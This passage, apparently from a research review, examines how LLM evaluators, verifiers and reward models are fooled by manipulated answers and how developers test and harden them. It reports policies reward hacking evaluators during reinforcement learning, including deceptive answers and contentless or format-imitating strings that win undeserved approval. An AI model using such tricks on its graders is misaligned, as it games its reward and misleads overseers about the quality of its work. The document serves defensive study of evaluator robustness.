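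| Qwen3 evaluators, no reasoning | Yes | Liu and colleagues | All policies hacked the reward |
| Qwen3-4B and 8B, reasoning | Yes | Liu and colleagues | Policies also fooled the gold standard |

Policies hacked evaluators with and without fine-tuning, so neither choice is a reliable defence. Only two of the studies train policies against both an evaluator fine-tuned on clean answers and its own base model, and their results are hard to combine. In Huang, Zeng and colleagues' study, the base model did better, possibly because the prompts differed. Liu and colleagues trained policies against Qwen3-4B before and after fine-tuning it. With the base model, rewards rose quickly but gold-standard scores improved only modestly. Policies trained against the fine-tuned version reached much higher gold-standard scores, but they did so by producing deceptive answers that the gold standard overrated.

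## Why is robustness usually checked only after training?

Before release, a developer who knows that some answers can fool an evaluator can add manipulated answers to the training data or reject any checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that accepts such answers. Seven published recipes from 2023 to 2026 give an idea of how often developers do either.

### Seven training recipes

Four of the recipes are from 2023 and 2024. *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to compare pairs of answers from five tuned models of similar size. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) used GPT-4 as the teacher and took answers from 11 models. For Auto-J, *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) started with pairs that people had already compared, and kept GPT-4's written judgment if its verdict matched theirs. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024)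 trained one model to score answers and another to compare them, then merged the two models' parameters.

The newer recipes mostly add data. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, trained a family of evaluators called FARE on 2.5 million examples. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, built a verifier from the responses of more than 50 models. *Judging the Justification* (2026) uses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people marked the better of two answers to real users' prompts.

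| Evaluator | Source of answers | Source of labels | Changes to the training data | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | 5 tuned models | GPT-3.5 | Dropped pairs whose verdict changed with the order | Agreement with people |
| JudgeLM | 11 models | GPT-4 | Swapped the order of answers; sometimes left out the reference | Agreement; consistency after swapping |
| Auto-J | Public preference datasets | GPT-4, where it matched people | Swapped the order of answers | Agreement; consistency after swapping; picking the best of up to 32 answers |
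| Prometheus 2 | 5 answers per instruction, one for each score | Scores from an earlier dataset; explanations from GPT-4 | Balanced the scores and verdicts | Agreement or correlation on 8 benchmarks |
| FARE | Existing datasets; 12 models | People, language models and known solutions | Inserted errors into correct tool calls | 7 benchmarks; reranking; reinforcement learning |
| CompassVerifier | More than 50 models | DeepSeek-V3, where its verdicts agreed across prompts | Added typical verifier errors, rewritten formulas and reworded prompts | Its own benchmark; reinforcement learning |
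| *Judging the Justification* | HelpSteer3 | People | Ranked explanations as well as verdicts | HelpSteer3 and two other benchmarks |

The main texts of the JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus 2 papers report agreement, correlation and consistency, but no test on answers written to fool the evaluator. Seven recipes are too few to show how common this omission is, and companies may run tests they don't publish.

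Some filtering makes the training data even cleaner. Wang and colleagues dropped examples where GPT-3.5 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, and Li, Sun and colleagues dropped examples where GPT-4 disagreed with people. Both filters remove wrong labels, but they probably also remove many of the answers that mislead a language model, which an evaluator most needs to learn from.

### Partial exceptions

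JudgeLM and Auto-J both train against one known weakness, a preference for answers in a certain position. The JudgeLM version that Zhu and colleagues used for comparisons had 7 billion parameters and 3,500 training examples. It kept the same verdict 73.5% of the time when the two answers swapped places. Adding a swapped copy of the training examples raised this to 78.9%, and raised agreement with GPT-4 from 75.9% to 76.5%. Training on 10,000 examples without swapping kept the verdict the same 78.3% of the time, so the swapped copies improved this measure about as much as almost tripling the data, without needing new labels.

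This is a narrow kind of hardening that doesn't necessarily protect against other manipulations. JudgeLM-13B was also trained on swapped examples, yet one of the attacks in RobustJudge nearly always succeeded against it.

Li, Sun and colleagues tested Auto-J by having it choose from many answers. A chat model wrote 32 answers to each question, the evaluator picked the one it rated highest, and GPT-4 rated the pick. An evaluator that overrates certain bad answers is more likely to pick one when it has more answers to choose from. For answers from LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, the average rating of Auto-J's picks rose from 8.21 with 8 answers to 8.34 with 32, while the average for an older evaluator, SteamSHP, fell from 8.02 to 7.84. The result is encouraging for Auto-J, but 32 answers is very few compared with a reinforcement learning run, and GPT-4 was also Auto-J's teacher, so the test could miss any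 weakness the two share.

To train FARE, Xu and colleagues inserted errors into correct tool calls, such as an extra argument or a value of the wrong type. The resulting answers are known to be wrong but look almost right, which teaches the evaluator to check details. They also used FARE as a verifier in reinforcement learning, where the trained models performed up to 14.1% better than those trained with a verifier that only matched strings. Severe reward hacking would probably have prevented that gain, so the experiment is indirect evidence that FARE is robust in that setting.

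CompassVerifier comes closest to hardening. Experts checked 5,000 labelled examples and recorded why verdicts had gone wrong. Liu, Liu and colleagues grouped the reasons into more than 20 error types and wrote templates for new training examples of each type. One aim was to stop the verifier from being too lenient with fluent answers that contain conceptual errors. The verifier can also output "invalid" for responses that are cut off, repeat themselves or refuse to answer, which make up about 7% of the test set.

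However, these errors came from ordinary responses, and one filter may have removed useful examples. Liu, Liu and colleagues considered a response too easy if three smaller Qwen2.5 models gave the same verdict on it, so they discarded every such response. But Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models often accept responses with no content. If all three models accepted such a response, the filter would discard an example that could have taught the verifier to reject it.

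It is therefore mostly right that robustness to deliberate manipulation is usually checked only after training, but the claim is too strong for robustness in general. Developers often train against the effect of an answer's position and sometimes against errors they have observed. The clearest case of training on misleading answers is the HarmBench safety classifier, whose developers repeatedly took answers it had misclassified and added them to its training data.

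### What standard benchmarks reward

Developers compare evaluators on shared benchmarks, so they can easily neglect whatever a benchmark leaves out. *JudgeBench* tests whether an evaluator can pick the correct answer to a hard question. Its original version has 350 pairs of answers: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair. The evaluator judges each pair in both orders and gets no credit if it contradicts itself or calls a tie both times.

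Using one writer for both answers keeps their style similar. The benchmark's designers also removed answers that an automatic checker had marked wrong only because of their format. These choices make the benchmark a better test of reasoning but also remove the surface differences that a manipulator would add. A strong preference for confident, well-formatted answers barely lowers an evaluator's score when both answers look equally confident and well formatted.

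RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, combines several older datasets on chat, safety and reasoning into 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. One of its sources is LLMBar, so some of the rejected answers may look better than the preferred ones, but these examples contribute only part of the overall score. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), RewardBench is the most widely used benchmark for reward models, although scores are close to the maximum and its design favours models trained on GPT-4's preferences. The paper uses RewardBench anyway because it remains popular, which is direct evidence that habit affects which tests researchers run.

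A third benchmark, RM-Bench, does test one kind of robustness, which *ReflectRM* (2026) describes as the ability to tell substance from stylistic distractions. *ReflectRM*, *CDRRM* (2026), *AdaJudge* (2026), *JudgePanel*, *Judging the Justification* and the FARE paper all report results on it, so a check for style bias has become common before release. However, the distractions are the same for every evaluator, whereas an author or a policy can look for whatever works on a particular evaluator.

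Training FARE-20B from gpt-oss-20B raised the JudgeBench score from 59.4% to 64.3%, but the RM-Bench score only from 89.9% to 90.5%. RM-Bench left less room to improve, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that the training neglected style.

Some developers also adapt their evaluators to the benchmarks. After its main training, JudgePanel adds a small set of extra parameters for each benchmark and trains them on 200 to 500 examples from related datasets. The examples are separate from the test questions, and training on them is a reasonable way to imitate use in a specialised field. It also shows how readily developers train for a situation once a benchmark measures it.

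### Eight possible explanations

Sources document the circumstances behind each explanation in the table below, but in each case it is an inference that those circumstances influence developers' choices.

| Explanation | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for ordinary answers are cheap | Developers used teacher models to save money | Manipulated answers would cost much more to label |
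| Developers select models on clean answers | Prometheus 2's developers chose a merging method by its performance | Most developers select checkpoints in a similar way |
| Manipulations come to light in use | Zhao and colleagues found one in a failed training run | Developers could not have prepared for them |
| Researchers share no standard set of attacks | A survey and the RobustJudge paper call existing work fragmented | A standard set would change how developers train |
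| The right label can be unclear | CompassVerifier's developers left ambiguous questions out of their benchmark | Unclear labels deter developers from using edited answers |
| Training on manipulated answers costs more | FARE's developers avoided reinforcement learning partly because of its cost | Cost also deters them from hardening |
| Developers fear rejecting good answers | CompassVerifier's developers trained it to be less strict about form | The same fear discourages hardening |
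| Outside testers can't retrain closed models | RobustJudge's developers reached a commercial evaluator only through its public interface | This also explains how researchers test open models |

### Cost and selection

Using teacher models to label examples saves a lot of money. Zhu and colleagues spent about $4,000 on 100,000 examples, or 4 cents each, and Wang and colleagues considered it impractical to collect labels from people on the scale they needed. Cost and scale explain why developers let models do the labelling, but not why they leave out manipulated answers. Some manipulated answers, such as a wrong answer with a misleading note, can keep their original labels. Keeping the label is also safer than asking the teacher again, since the manipulation might cause the teacher to mislabel the answer.

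Limited computing power is a better reason, at least for the more thorough methods. Xu and colleagues chose a simple form of supervised training because reinforcement learning takes too much computing power to apply easily to millions of examples. A method such as Adv-RM, which searches for answers that fool a reward model and then trains on them, needs additional computing power for the search.

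Known manipulations are much easier to include in training. Li, Sun and colleagues doubled Auto-J's pairwise data to show both orders, then duplicated the single-answer examples to keep the balance, so they accepted twice the training compute to reduce one bias. Adding manipulated answers equal to 1% of FARE's training data would add 25,000 examples to the existing 2.5 million.

Using manipulated answers only to choose a checkpoint costs even less. Suppose checkpoint A gives the correct verdict on 85% of clean answers and 80% of manipulated ones, while checkpoint B does so on 84% and 98%. A developer who looks only at clean answers will choose A. If a share w of the validation set consists of manipulated answers, B has the higher overall accuracy when:

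18w > 1 − w, or w > 1/19

That is about 5.3%, so 600 manipulated answers in a validation set of 10,000 would be enough to change the choice. Such a test would add little work. Li, Sun and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps during Auto-J's 675 training steps, so a developer in their position would need to run the test only 13 times.

Kim and colleagues, for example, compared several ways to merge their two models and kept the one with the best ordinary performance. Such a procedure would favour a more robust model only if robustness also improved ordinary performance.

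### Unclear labels and strict evaluators

The right label can be hard to determine even for clean answers. A formula equivalent to the reference is usually correct, but Liu, Liu and colleagues point out that it should be rejected if the question asked for a simplified expression. They excluded proofs, open-ended problems and numerical answers with no clear tolerance from their test set. Zhu and colleagues found that showing GPT-4 a reference answer changed its scores and judgments for most of their examples.

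An edited answer is harder to label when the edit might have improved it. If someone rewrites a summary in clearer prose and the developer keeps the old score, the evaluator may learn to ignore a real improvement. This is a good reason to be careful with changes of style. But when the task is to match a reference answer, the correct label is obvious for a blank response, a false claim that the grading is finished, or a wrong number in a better layout.

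Developers also have good reason to worry about strictness, since a verifier that rejects correct answers gives a policy the wrong reward. For CompassVerifier, Liu, Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each reference formula in one to three equivalent forms, so that the verifier would learn to accept correct answers in unfamiliar notation. Developers worried that hardening will make an evaluator too strict can measure how many more correct answers it rejects afterward. The worry is a reason to avoid hardening only if that increase is large.

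### Late discoveries and scattered research

PandaLM, JudgeLM and Auto-J all date from 2023, when there was little published work on attacks against evaluators. The 2026 survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* covers attack studies from 2024 onwards, and Zhao and colleagues did not report the effect of responses with no content until 2025. The developers of the earliest evaluators could hardly have trained them on manipulations that nobody had described. That excuse is much weaker for evaluators released in 2026, at least for manipulations that are now well known.

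The survey also explains that this knowledge may spread slowly because relevant papers are scattered across research on language processing, software security and AI safety, and people who build evaluators may not read the papers about attacking them. The survey's outline for setting up an evaluator puts robustness tests last, after choosing the model and designing the prompt. It treats the model's parameters as fixed by then, so a bad result could lead to a different prompt or model, but not to further training.

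A standard set of attacks would make evaluators easier to compare and would give developers a score to improve. But developers can start training evaluators against attacks without one, using any published manipulation. A standard set would also become less useful as a test once many developers had trained on it.

Papers use the word "robust" in different senses, which may hide the gap. Li, Sun and colleagues call Auto-J robust because its verdicts stay the same when the answers swap places. Kim and colleagues use the word for an evaluator that generalises beyond its training data, and Liu, Liu and colleagues use it for a verifier that handles unusual answers. All three properties are useful, but a reader could easily mistake any of them for resistance to manipulation.

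### Tests by outsiders

Someone who can access an evaluator only through a public interface can test it but not retrain it. Li, Xu and colleagues had only this kind of access to Alibaba Cloud's evaluator. The eight defences in RobustJudge all leave the evaluator unchanged. Three try to detect a manipulated answer before the evaluator reads it, and the other five change the prompt or process the input.

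None of these defences was best on every measure. Splitting the text into different tokens reduced successful attacks the most, but it also made ordinary grading much worse. Asking a language model whether an answer looked manipulated balanced the two better, but required an extra model call for each answer. These results are useful to people who can't change their evaluator, but they don't show how much better retraining would work.

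Lack of access can't be the whole explanation, since RobustJudge also covers open models such as JudgeLM, which researchers can retrain. It also applies only to outsiders, because the developer of a closed model can retrain it at any time. Another reason is that keeping the models fixed lets a tester compare many attacks and defences on the same evaluators.

### The case for testing afterwards

Even a developer who trains an evaluator on manipulated answers needs a separate test after training. If the evaluator has learned to reject ten particular empty responses, its performance on those ten doesn't show whether it will reject an eleventh. The developer can test this with manipulations they haven't used for training or for choosing a checkpoint.

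Using a test to choose a checkpoint can bias the chosen checkpoint's score, even if the model never trains on that test. Suppose 20 checkpoints each accept 10% of manipulated answers, and a developer tests each one on 200 such answers. The standard error of each measured rate is about 2.1 percentage points. If the measurement errors are independent, the best-scoring checkpoint will typically appear to accept only about 6%, although it is no better than the others. Checkpoints from the same run tend to make similar mistakes, so the real effect would usually be smaller. The developer still needs fresh answers to measure the chosen checkpoint fairly.

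It is also hard to predict an evaluator's behavior from how it was trained. Singh and colleagues measured how much accuracy their evaluators lost on newer mathematics answers and found no consistent pattern across base models or training methods, so they recommend testing each model separately. They used clean answers, and manipulated answers probably make behavior even harder to predict.

Outsiders may also try things the developer did not think of. A developer who had run only ready-made attacks might have considered Alibaba's evaluator safe, but Li, Xu and colleagues found its weakness with a search. Tests after training can also miss weaknesses, but an independent tester is less likely to share the developer's assumptions about what to look for.

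A developer can train an evaluator on manipulated answers and still test it independently, as long as the final test uses different manipulations from the earlier stages. For example, the developer can train on some kinds of manipulation, use others to choose a checkpoint, and leave the rest to a tester who reveals them only after the evaluator is finished.

The current practice of testing the finished evaluator independently is justified, and would remain necessary however well developers trained it. Developers also have good reason to be cautious about resource-intensive searches for new manipulations and about edits that might improve an answer. But leaving well-known manipulations with obvious labels out of both training and checkpoint selection looks mostly like habit, and the most popular benchmarks give developers little reason to change it.

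## What do checks made after training miss?

A trained evaluator can pass a robustness test without being robust if the tester tried the wrong manipulations or counted failures in a way that hides them. Published tests of the same verifiers differ so much that a single good result is weak evidence of robustness.

### One verifier, many false positive rates

Li, Wu and Liu tested Omni-Judge, a verifier fine-tuned from Llama 3 8B, in several ways. They began with the ten contentless responses from Zhao and colleagues' test, then used short strings that a program had found using six general-purpose models. In the table, a question counts as a false positive if the verifier accepted at least one response or string in the set.

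| Test of Omni-Judge | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Ten known responses | At most 0.34% on any of four question sets |
| 265 strings found with Llama models | 99.1% |
| 572 strings found with Qwen and Gemma models | 30.4% |
| The same 572, minus those with special markers or words like "answer" | 1.4% |
| About 830 strings, each added to a wrong answer | 58.1% |

A developer who ran only the first test would have considered Omni-Judge safe. Searching with Qwen and Gemma models would have revealed a problem, but a much smaller one than searching with Llama models reveals. Many of the Llama strings imitate the markers that separate turns in Llama's chat format, which probably explains why they work so well on a verifier built from Llama. The 30.4% is an average over datasets with very different rates, including 2.0% on AIME and 62.3% on GSM8K.

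Searching for adversarial answers with Omni-Judge itself found very little. Of the 526 strings that got a positive verdict, 491 contained the reference answer to at least one of the test questions, so Omni-Judge was often right to accept them. An automatic test can easily count such correct verdicts as failures. The other 35 strings each worked on only one question. Omni-Judge's own likely outputs are attempts at an answer, whereas general-purpose models more often produce the formatting that fools it.

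By contrast, General-Verifier rarely accepted the large set of strings, so Li, Wu and Liu wrote ten manipulations that insert a false reference answer into the submitted text. At least one of the ten worked on 32 of 100 MATH questions, but only on 1 of 100 GSM8K questions. Neither the strings nor the manipulations included the unfinished solutions that led to collapse in all five training runs with this verifier.

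### Counting any success

Trying many manipulations raises the attack success rate partly because the attacker gets more chances, just as false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts in jailbreak tests. If each of 936 strings independently fooled an evaluator on a random 0.5% of questions, at least one would work on about 99% of questions.

Li, Wu and Liu measured this effect for Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model, on 12,000 MATH questions. They ranked the strings by how many questions each worked on, then counted successes for larger and larger sets.

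| Strings in the set | Questions where at least one worked |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32.7% |
| 2 | 44.1% |
| 10 | 61.5% |
| 70 | 71.0% |
| 936 | 99.85% |

The best strings tend to work on the same questions. If ten strings as good as the best one succeeded independently, at least one would work on 98% of questions, rather than the actual 61.5%. Each of the remaining 866 strings is weaker, but together they work on nearly all the questions that the top 70 miss.

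The right figure depends on the attacker. An attacker who submits once, without seeing the verdict, can expect a success rate of at most 32.7% from these strings, and only by already knowing which one is best. An attacker who can resubmit the same answer hundreds of times could approach 99.85%. A policy in reinforcement learning falls between the two, since it gets many attempts but has to learn which string suits which question.

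The high rates come only partly from the way successes are counted, because the median string by itself fooled the evaluator on 30.3% of questions across 22 combinations of model and dataset. One ordinary English word made Qwen3-30B accept between 50% and 87% of wrong responses, depending on the dataset. Removing special formatting from submissions would not stop this kind of attack, and when Li, Wu and Liu tried it on Qwen3-30B, the false positive rate went from 96% to 97%.

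A success rate also needs a baseline. LMUnit-70B, an evaluator fine-tuned to give scores from 1 to 5, gave a 4 or 5 to 80.9% of bad answers that contained one of the strings, compared with 37.7% of bad answers without any manipulation. The difference of 43 percentage points is large, but it somewhat overstates the attack's effect because the 80.9% averages the results of the best string at each of six lengths.

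### Replacing an answer or adding to it

In most of these tests, as in Zhao and colleagues' test, the string replaces the whole answer. Li, Wu and Liu also tested evaluators on wrong answers, taken from other questions, with a string added at the end. Without the string, the evaluators accepted at most 2% of these answers.

Replacing the whole answer with an adversarial string usually produces more false positives than adding the string to a wrong answer. Qwen3-30B's false-positive rate was 98.3% when strings from other model families replaced the answer, but 23.0% when strings were added to a wrong one. A likely reason is that a visible wrong result contradicts the reference, while a string alone gives the evaluator nothing to compare. Multi-sub, the verifier fine-tuned on ordinary examples, and Zhao and colleagues' hardened Master-RM each accepted nothing on any of 200 questions, which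 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.9%.

Omni-Judge is an exception on one dataset, Multi-subject RLVR, where its rate was 70.0% when strings were added to an answer and 49.5% when they replaced it. The two tests used different questions and sets of strings, so the reversal may not mean much, but testers can't assume that replacement is always the worst case.

Adding a string to an answer is the more realistic test for a person who wants a higher grade on a real submission. Replacing the answer is realistic for reinforcement learning, where the policy doesn't have to attempt the question.

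### Why do two papers disagree about the same verifier?

In Zhao and colleagues' test, General-Verifier accepted a blank response on 66.8% of MATH questions and another of the ten contentless responses on 87.0% of AIME questions. In Li, Wu and Liu's later test, its false positive rate on the ten responses was near zero. Omni-Judge's results also differed. It accepted the blank response on 49.4% of MATH questions in Zhao and colleagues' test, but its false positive rate was at most 0.34% in the later one.

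The counting rule can't explain this. If a question counts whenever any of the ten responses works, the rate must be at least as high as the rate for the most successful response. Li, Wu and Liu should have found higher rates than Zhao and colleagues, but they found lower ones. The questions came from the same four sources, although the exact selections differed. Both papers name the same public model and include the same prompt, which instructs General-Verifier to reason step by step and finish with a "final decision".

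The most plausible explanation is that the researchers read the verdict differently. Zhao and colleagues extracted it from the verifier's written response. Li, Wu and Liu define it by comparing the scores for "yes" and "no" at the first token, and they limited responses to five tokens. General-Verifier would not have finished its reasoning in five tokens. Omni-Judge has a similar problem because it copies out the submitted answer before writing TRUE or FALSE.

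Three other observations fit this explanation. The two papers agree on Multi-sub, which outputs only YES or NO. Li, Wu and Liu confirmed on 1,000 prompts that the first token contains the verdict, but only for five general-purpose models. In the training runs that collapsed, General-Verifier made its error while reasoning, by supplying an answer that the policy had not given. A test that takes the verdict before the reasoning would miss this kind of error.

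Neither paper tests the explanation, and there is some evidence against it. In the test with false reference answers, General-Verifier accepted at least 99% of correct answers, so Li, Wu and Liu's method can't have been returning NO to everything. Scoring the same responses both ways would settle the question. Until someone does, Zhao and colleagues' higher rates are a safer guide to how these verifiers behave in use, because people normally let them finish. The contrast between Omni-Judge's 0.34% and 99.1% is then partly an artefact, because the ten known responses would probably have exposed the weakness if the tester had read the full report.

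The prompt can change a result just as much. Zhao and colleagues' rates for Qwen2.5-72B shifted sharply when they asked for reasoning or left out the question, and reasoning helped on some datasets but hurt on others. In RobustJudge, Li, Xu and colleagues found that an evaluator's robustness depended heavily on the prompt template, and that they could improve robustness by choosing the template's components for it. A test result therefore applies to an evaluator together with its prompt, so a developer who later rewrites the prompt needs to test again.

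### Consistent verdicts that are wrong

Many checks made after training swap the order of two answers and count how often the verdict stays the same, so they miss an evaluator that picks the wrong answer in both orders. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a pair as a success only if the evaluator picks the better answer both times, as Singh and colleagues also do.

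They built their own test by having GPT-4o write a correct answer and a subtly flawed one to each of 2,092 questions. The flaw is an invented fact, a reversed piece of logic, an overstated claim or a missing condition. Another model made 139 of these pairs harder by giving the correct answer a minor fault and the flawed one some accurate extra detail. For this harder set, the paper gives each evaluator's average accuracy over both orders and the share of pairs it judged correctly in both. A pair judged correctly in only one order adds half a point to the average:

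average accuracy = share right in both orders + ½ × share right in one order

Solving for the second share gives the consistency figures below.

| Evaluator | Same verdict in both orders | Right in both | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 51% | 32% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 58% | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 39% | 37% |

GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in both answer orders about three-quarters of the time, but nearly half of those verdicts were wrong. It was 4 points less consistent than Llama-3.3-70B, but the share of pairs it got right in both orders was 19 points lower. GPT-4o was slightly more consistent than Llama but less often right, although 139 pairs are too few to be sure of small differences. None of these models was fine-tuned as an evaluator, and all are from 2025 or earlier, but any evaluator that compares two answers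 can give the same wrong verdict in both orders.

The results also depend on which items are tested. On the full set, most of the seven evaluators scored above 90% on most measures, so the test barely distinguished them. On a subset of 245 pairs that at least one evaluator had failed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in both orders on 86.0% and GPT-4o on 25.2%, a gap of 61 points. On the 139 pairs chosen without looking at the evaluators' errors, the gap was 20 points. Testing an evaluator on its past failures is a good way to find weaknesses, but it exaggerates how bad that evaluator is.

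*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* also compares JudgeBench with JudgeBench-Pro, an adversarial version whose answers contain features known to bias evaluators. On JudgeBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 performed almost equally, judging 68.3% and 66.4% of pairs correctly in both answer orders. On JudgeBench-Pro, they scored 34.5% and 15.6%. A developer who tested them only on JudgeBench might reasonably have chosen Haiku because it is cheaper, without learning that it was less than half as accurate as Sonnet on adversarial answers.

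### Verdicts that change when someone objects

Repeating a test is another common check. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini compare 100 pairs of answers and then asked them again. Only 2 of the 200 verdicts changed when the prompt was the same, and none changed after a neutral request to reconsider. But the evaluators reversed 49% of their verdicts when a follow-up message argued for the answer they had rejected, and 74% when the message said that experts disagreed. Where human preferences were available, 64% of the reversals moved away from those preferences.

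The results differed in a second version of the experiment, where Dutta and Moharir chose which answer the message would support without regard to the evaluator's first verdict. About half of the messages therefore supported the answer the evaluator had already picked. Verdicts changed in 19.4% of cases, but they did not shift towards the supported answer. The reported figures imply that the evaluators dropped their first verdict about 18% of the time when the message opposed it and about 21% of the time when the message agreed with it.

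The evaluators therefore seem to have reacted to being challenged, whichever answer the message favoured. Someone who objects to a verdict might get it reversed but couldn't reliably choose the outcome. The 49% figure also didn't hold in the second version, where messages opposing the first verdict reversed far fewer verdicts, so the two versions must differ in something besides the choice of answer.

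An author who submits a single answer normally can't argue with the evaluator afterwards, so this weakness matters mainly where people can appeal a grade or where several models discuss one. The weakness didn't show in the evaluators' stated confidence, which was between 70 and 100 for every verdict, including those they later reversed.

### A broader set of tests

Running several kinds of test on the same evaluator covers more of these gaps. The Judge Reliability Harness (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), an open-source program from the research organisation RAND, generates such tests from a developer's own data. Some tests change an answer's layout, wording or length without changing its quality, and one repeats the same input. Another rewrites the answer so that the correct verdict changes, which catches an evaluator that accepts everything. The program can also write answers for every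 level of a scoring scale and edit records of AI agents at work.

People can check each edited answer before the evaluator sees it. Reviewers accepted every edit to the short texts, but when the program tried to introduce a violation into 16 agent records, they had to correct 14 of them.

Dev and colleagues tried the program with four general-purpose evaluators on four benchmarks, and none was reliable on all of them. On the agent records, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 15 of 16 records edited to comply with the rules but only 11 of 16 edited to break them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on the rule-breaking records, recognising 14 of them and 12 of the compliant ones. A test with only one kind of edit would have made one of these two evaluators look better than it was.

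Most of these tests used ten items, which is too few to rank the evaluators. An evaluator that passes all ten could still have a true failure rate as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). The program also compares each verdict with the expected one, not with the evaluator's own verdict on the unedited answer, so some failures may be ordinary mistakes that the edit did not cause. On school essays scored from 1 to 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to 40% of paraphrased essays. But its scores across the essay tests differed from the expected ones by 0.34 points on average, so many of its errors must have been small.

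The program tests evaluators with a fixed list of edits and doesn't search for edits that fool a particular evaluator. It would probably detect sensitivity to layout or length, but it might not find the strings that fool Omni-Judge. A thorough check needs both a broad set of ordinary edits and a search.

### What a good report should state

Readers can interpret a robustness result only if they know how the tester obtained it. A useful report gives:

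- the exact version of the evaluator, its full prompt, and whether the tester read the verdict before or after any written reasoning;
- how often the evaluator accepts correct answers, and how often it accepts wrong ones that nobody has manipulated;
- the kinds of manipulation, where they came from, and whether the tester adapted them to this evaluator;
- whether each manipulation replaced the answer or was an addition to it;
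- the success rate of the best single manipulation as well as the rate for the whole set, with separate figures for each dataset;
- for pairs of answers, the shares that the evaluator got right in both orders, wrong in both, and right in only one;
- the number of items, and the highest failure rate that the result can't rule out.

If a tester finds no failures in n independent items, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That limit is 0.3% for 1,000 items, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Even 0.1% may be too high for reinforcement learning. If the evaluator grades a policy's answers a million times, the policy would receive about 1,000 undeserved rewards at that rate before it had learned to seek them out.

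Testers should also let other researchers examine the individual verdicts, because readers can't tell from a summary whether two papers disagree about an evaluator or only about how to read its output. Publishing the manipulation strings would help attackers, so Li, Wu and Liu plan to release them, along with the verdict on each question, only to researchers who register.

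## Does training on adversarial answers make an evaluator robust?

Training an evaluator on adversarial answers usually teaches it to reject nearly all the manipulations in its training data, and often some that were not there. How well it rejects other manipulations depends heavily on which examples the developer adds. In one set of experiments, several adversarially trained versions of a verifier accepted more held-out manipulations than the original did.

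### First sentences labelled NO

Zhao and colleagues built the hardened verifier Master-RM by adding one kind of wrong answer to the 160,000 ordinary examples behind Multi-sub:

1. Draw 20,000 questions at random from the ordinary examples.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each.
3. Delete everything after the first sentence and label what remains NO.
4. Fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples with the usual cross-entropy loss.

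A solution to the train problem might begin with the statement that the journey time is the difference between two clock times. This is a sensible start but gives no result, so the correct label is NO and nobody has to mark it by hand. Zhao and colleagues also checked that none of the ten contentless responses in their test were among the added sentences.

The additions make up a ninth of the data, so training now minimises:

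average loss = 8/9 × (loss on ordinary answers) + 1/9 × (loss on first sentences)

A verifier that accepts bare openings can no longer reach a low loss, but the formula still doesn't include other manipulations.

The table compares the verifiers on the ten-response test and on two sets of ordinary answers.

| Verifier | Training data | Average false positive rate | Worst case | VerifyBench accuracy | VerifyBench-Hard accuracy |
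|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None for grading | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.05% | 80.20% |
| Multi-sub | 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.00% | 82.50% |
| Master-RM 7B | The same, plus 20,000 first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.45% | 84.40% |
| Master-RM 32B | As for the 7B version | 0.8% | 5.4% | 95.15% | 86.80% |

Multi-sub and Master-RM 7B started from the same model and use the same prompt, so comparing them is fairer than comparing Multi-sub with its base model. Each is still a single training run, and the two runs may have used different settings.

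Almost all of the improvement was on NaturalReasoning, where Multi-sub had made nearly all its errors. Each evaluator judged ten responses to each of 5,000 questions, or 50,000 responses in total. Multi-sub gave about 2,600 false positives, and Master-RM 7B gave about 370.

The protection extended to blank responses, although every added example contained words. On NaturalReasoning, Multi-sub accepted a blank response 11.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Master-RM 7B. This may be because the verifier learned to check for a result, which would lead it to reject any response without one. A larger base model didn't help, since the 32B version accepted 3.6% of the contentless responses on NaturalReasoning, five times the 7B version's rate.

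### The same verifier on a larger set of strings

Li, Wu and Liu repeated the ten-response test on four of the question sets, then tested the much larger collection of strings from their search. In both tests, a question counted as a false positive if the evaluator accepted any of the strings in place of the answer.

| Questions | Ten responses: Multi-sub | Ten responses: Master-RM 7B | Larger set: Multi-sub | Larger set: Master-RM 7B |
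|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.25% | 2.25% |
| MATH | 0.55% | 0.00% | 10.77% | 9.63% |
| GSM8K | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.18% | 8.86% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 0.63% | 0.02% | 2.48% | 2.33% |

On the larger set, the 20,000 additional examples made almost no difference. Both verifiers resisted these strings far better than most general-purpose models, but that resistance must come mainly from the base model, ordinary examples and prompt they share. Master-RM's near-zero rate therefore applies to responses that resemble its added examples, and doesn't show that the verifier resists manipulation in general.

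The comparison leaves out NaturalReasoning, the only set where Multi-sub had much room to improve in the first test. The added sentences might protect against new strings on open-ended questions too, but neither paper tests this.

### Hardening with strings from a search

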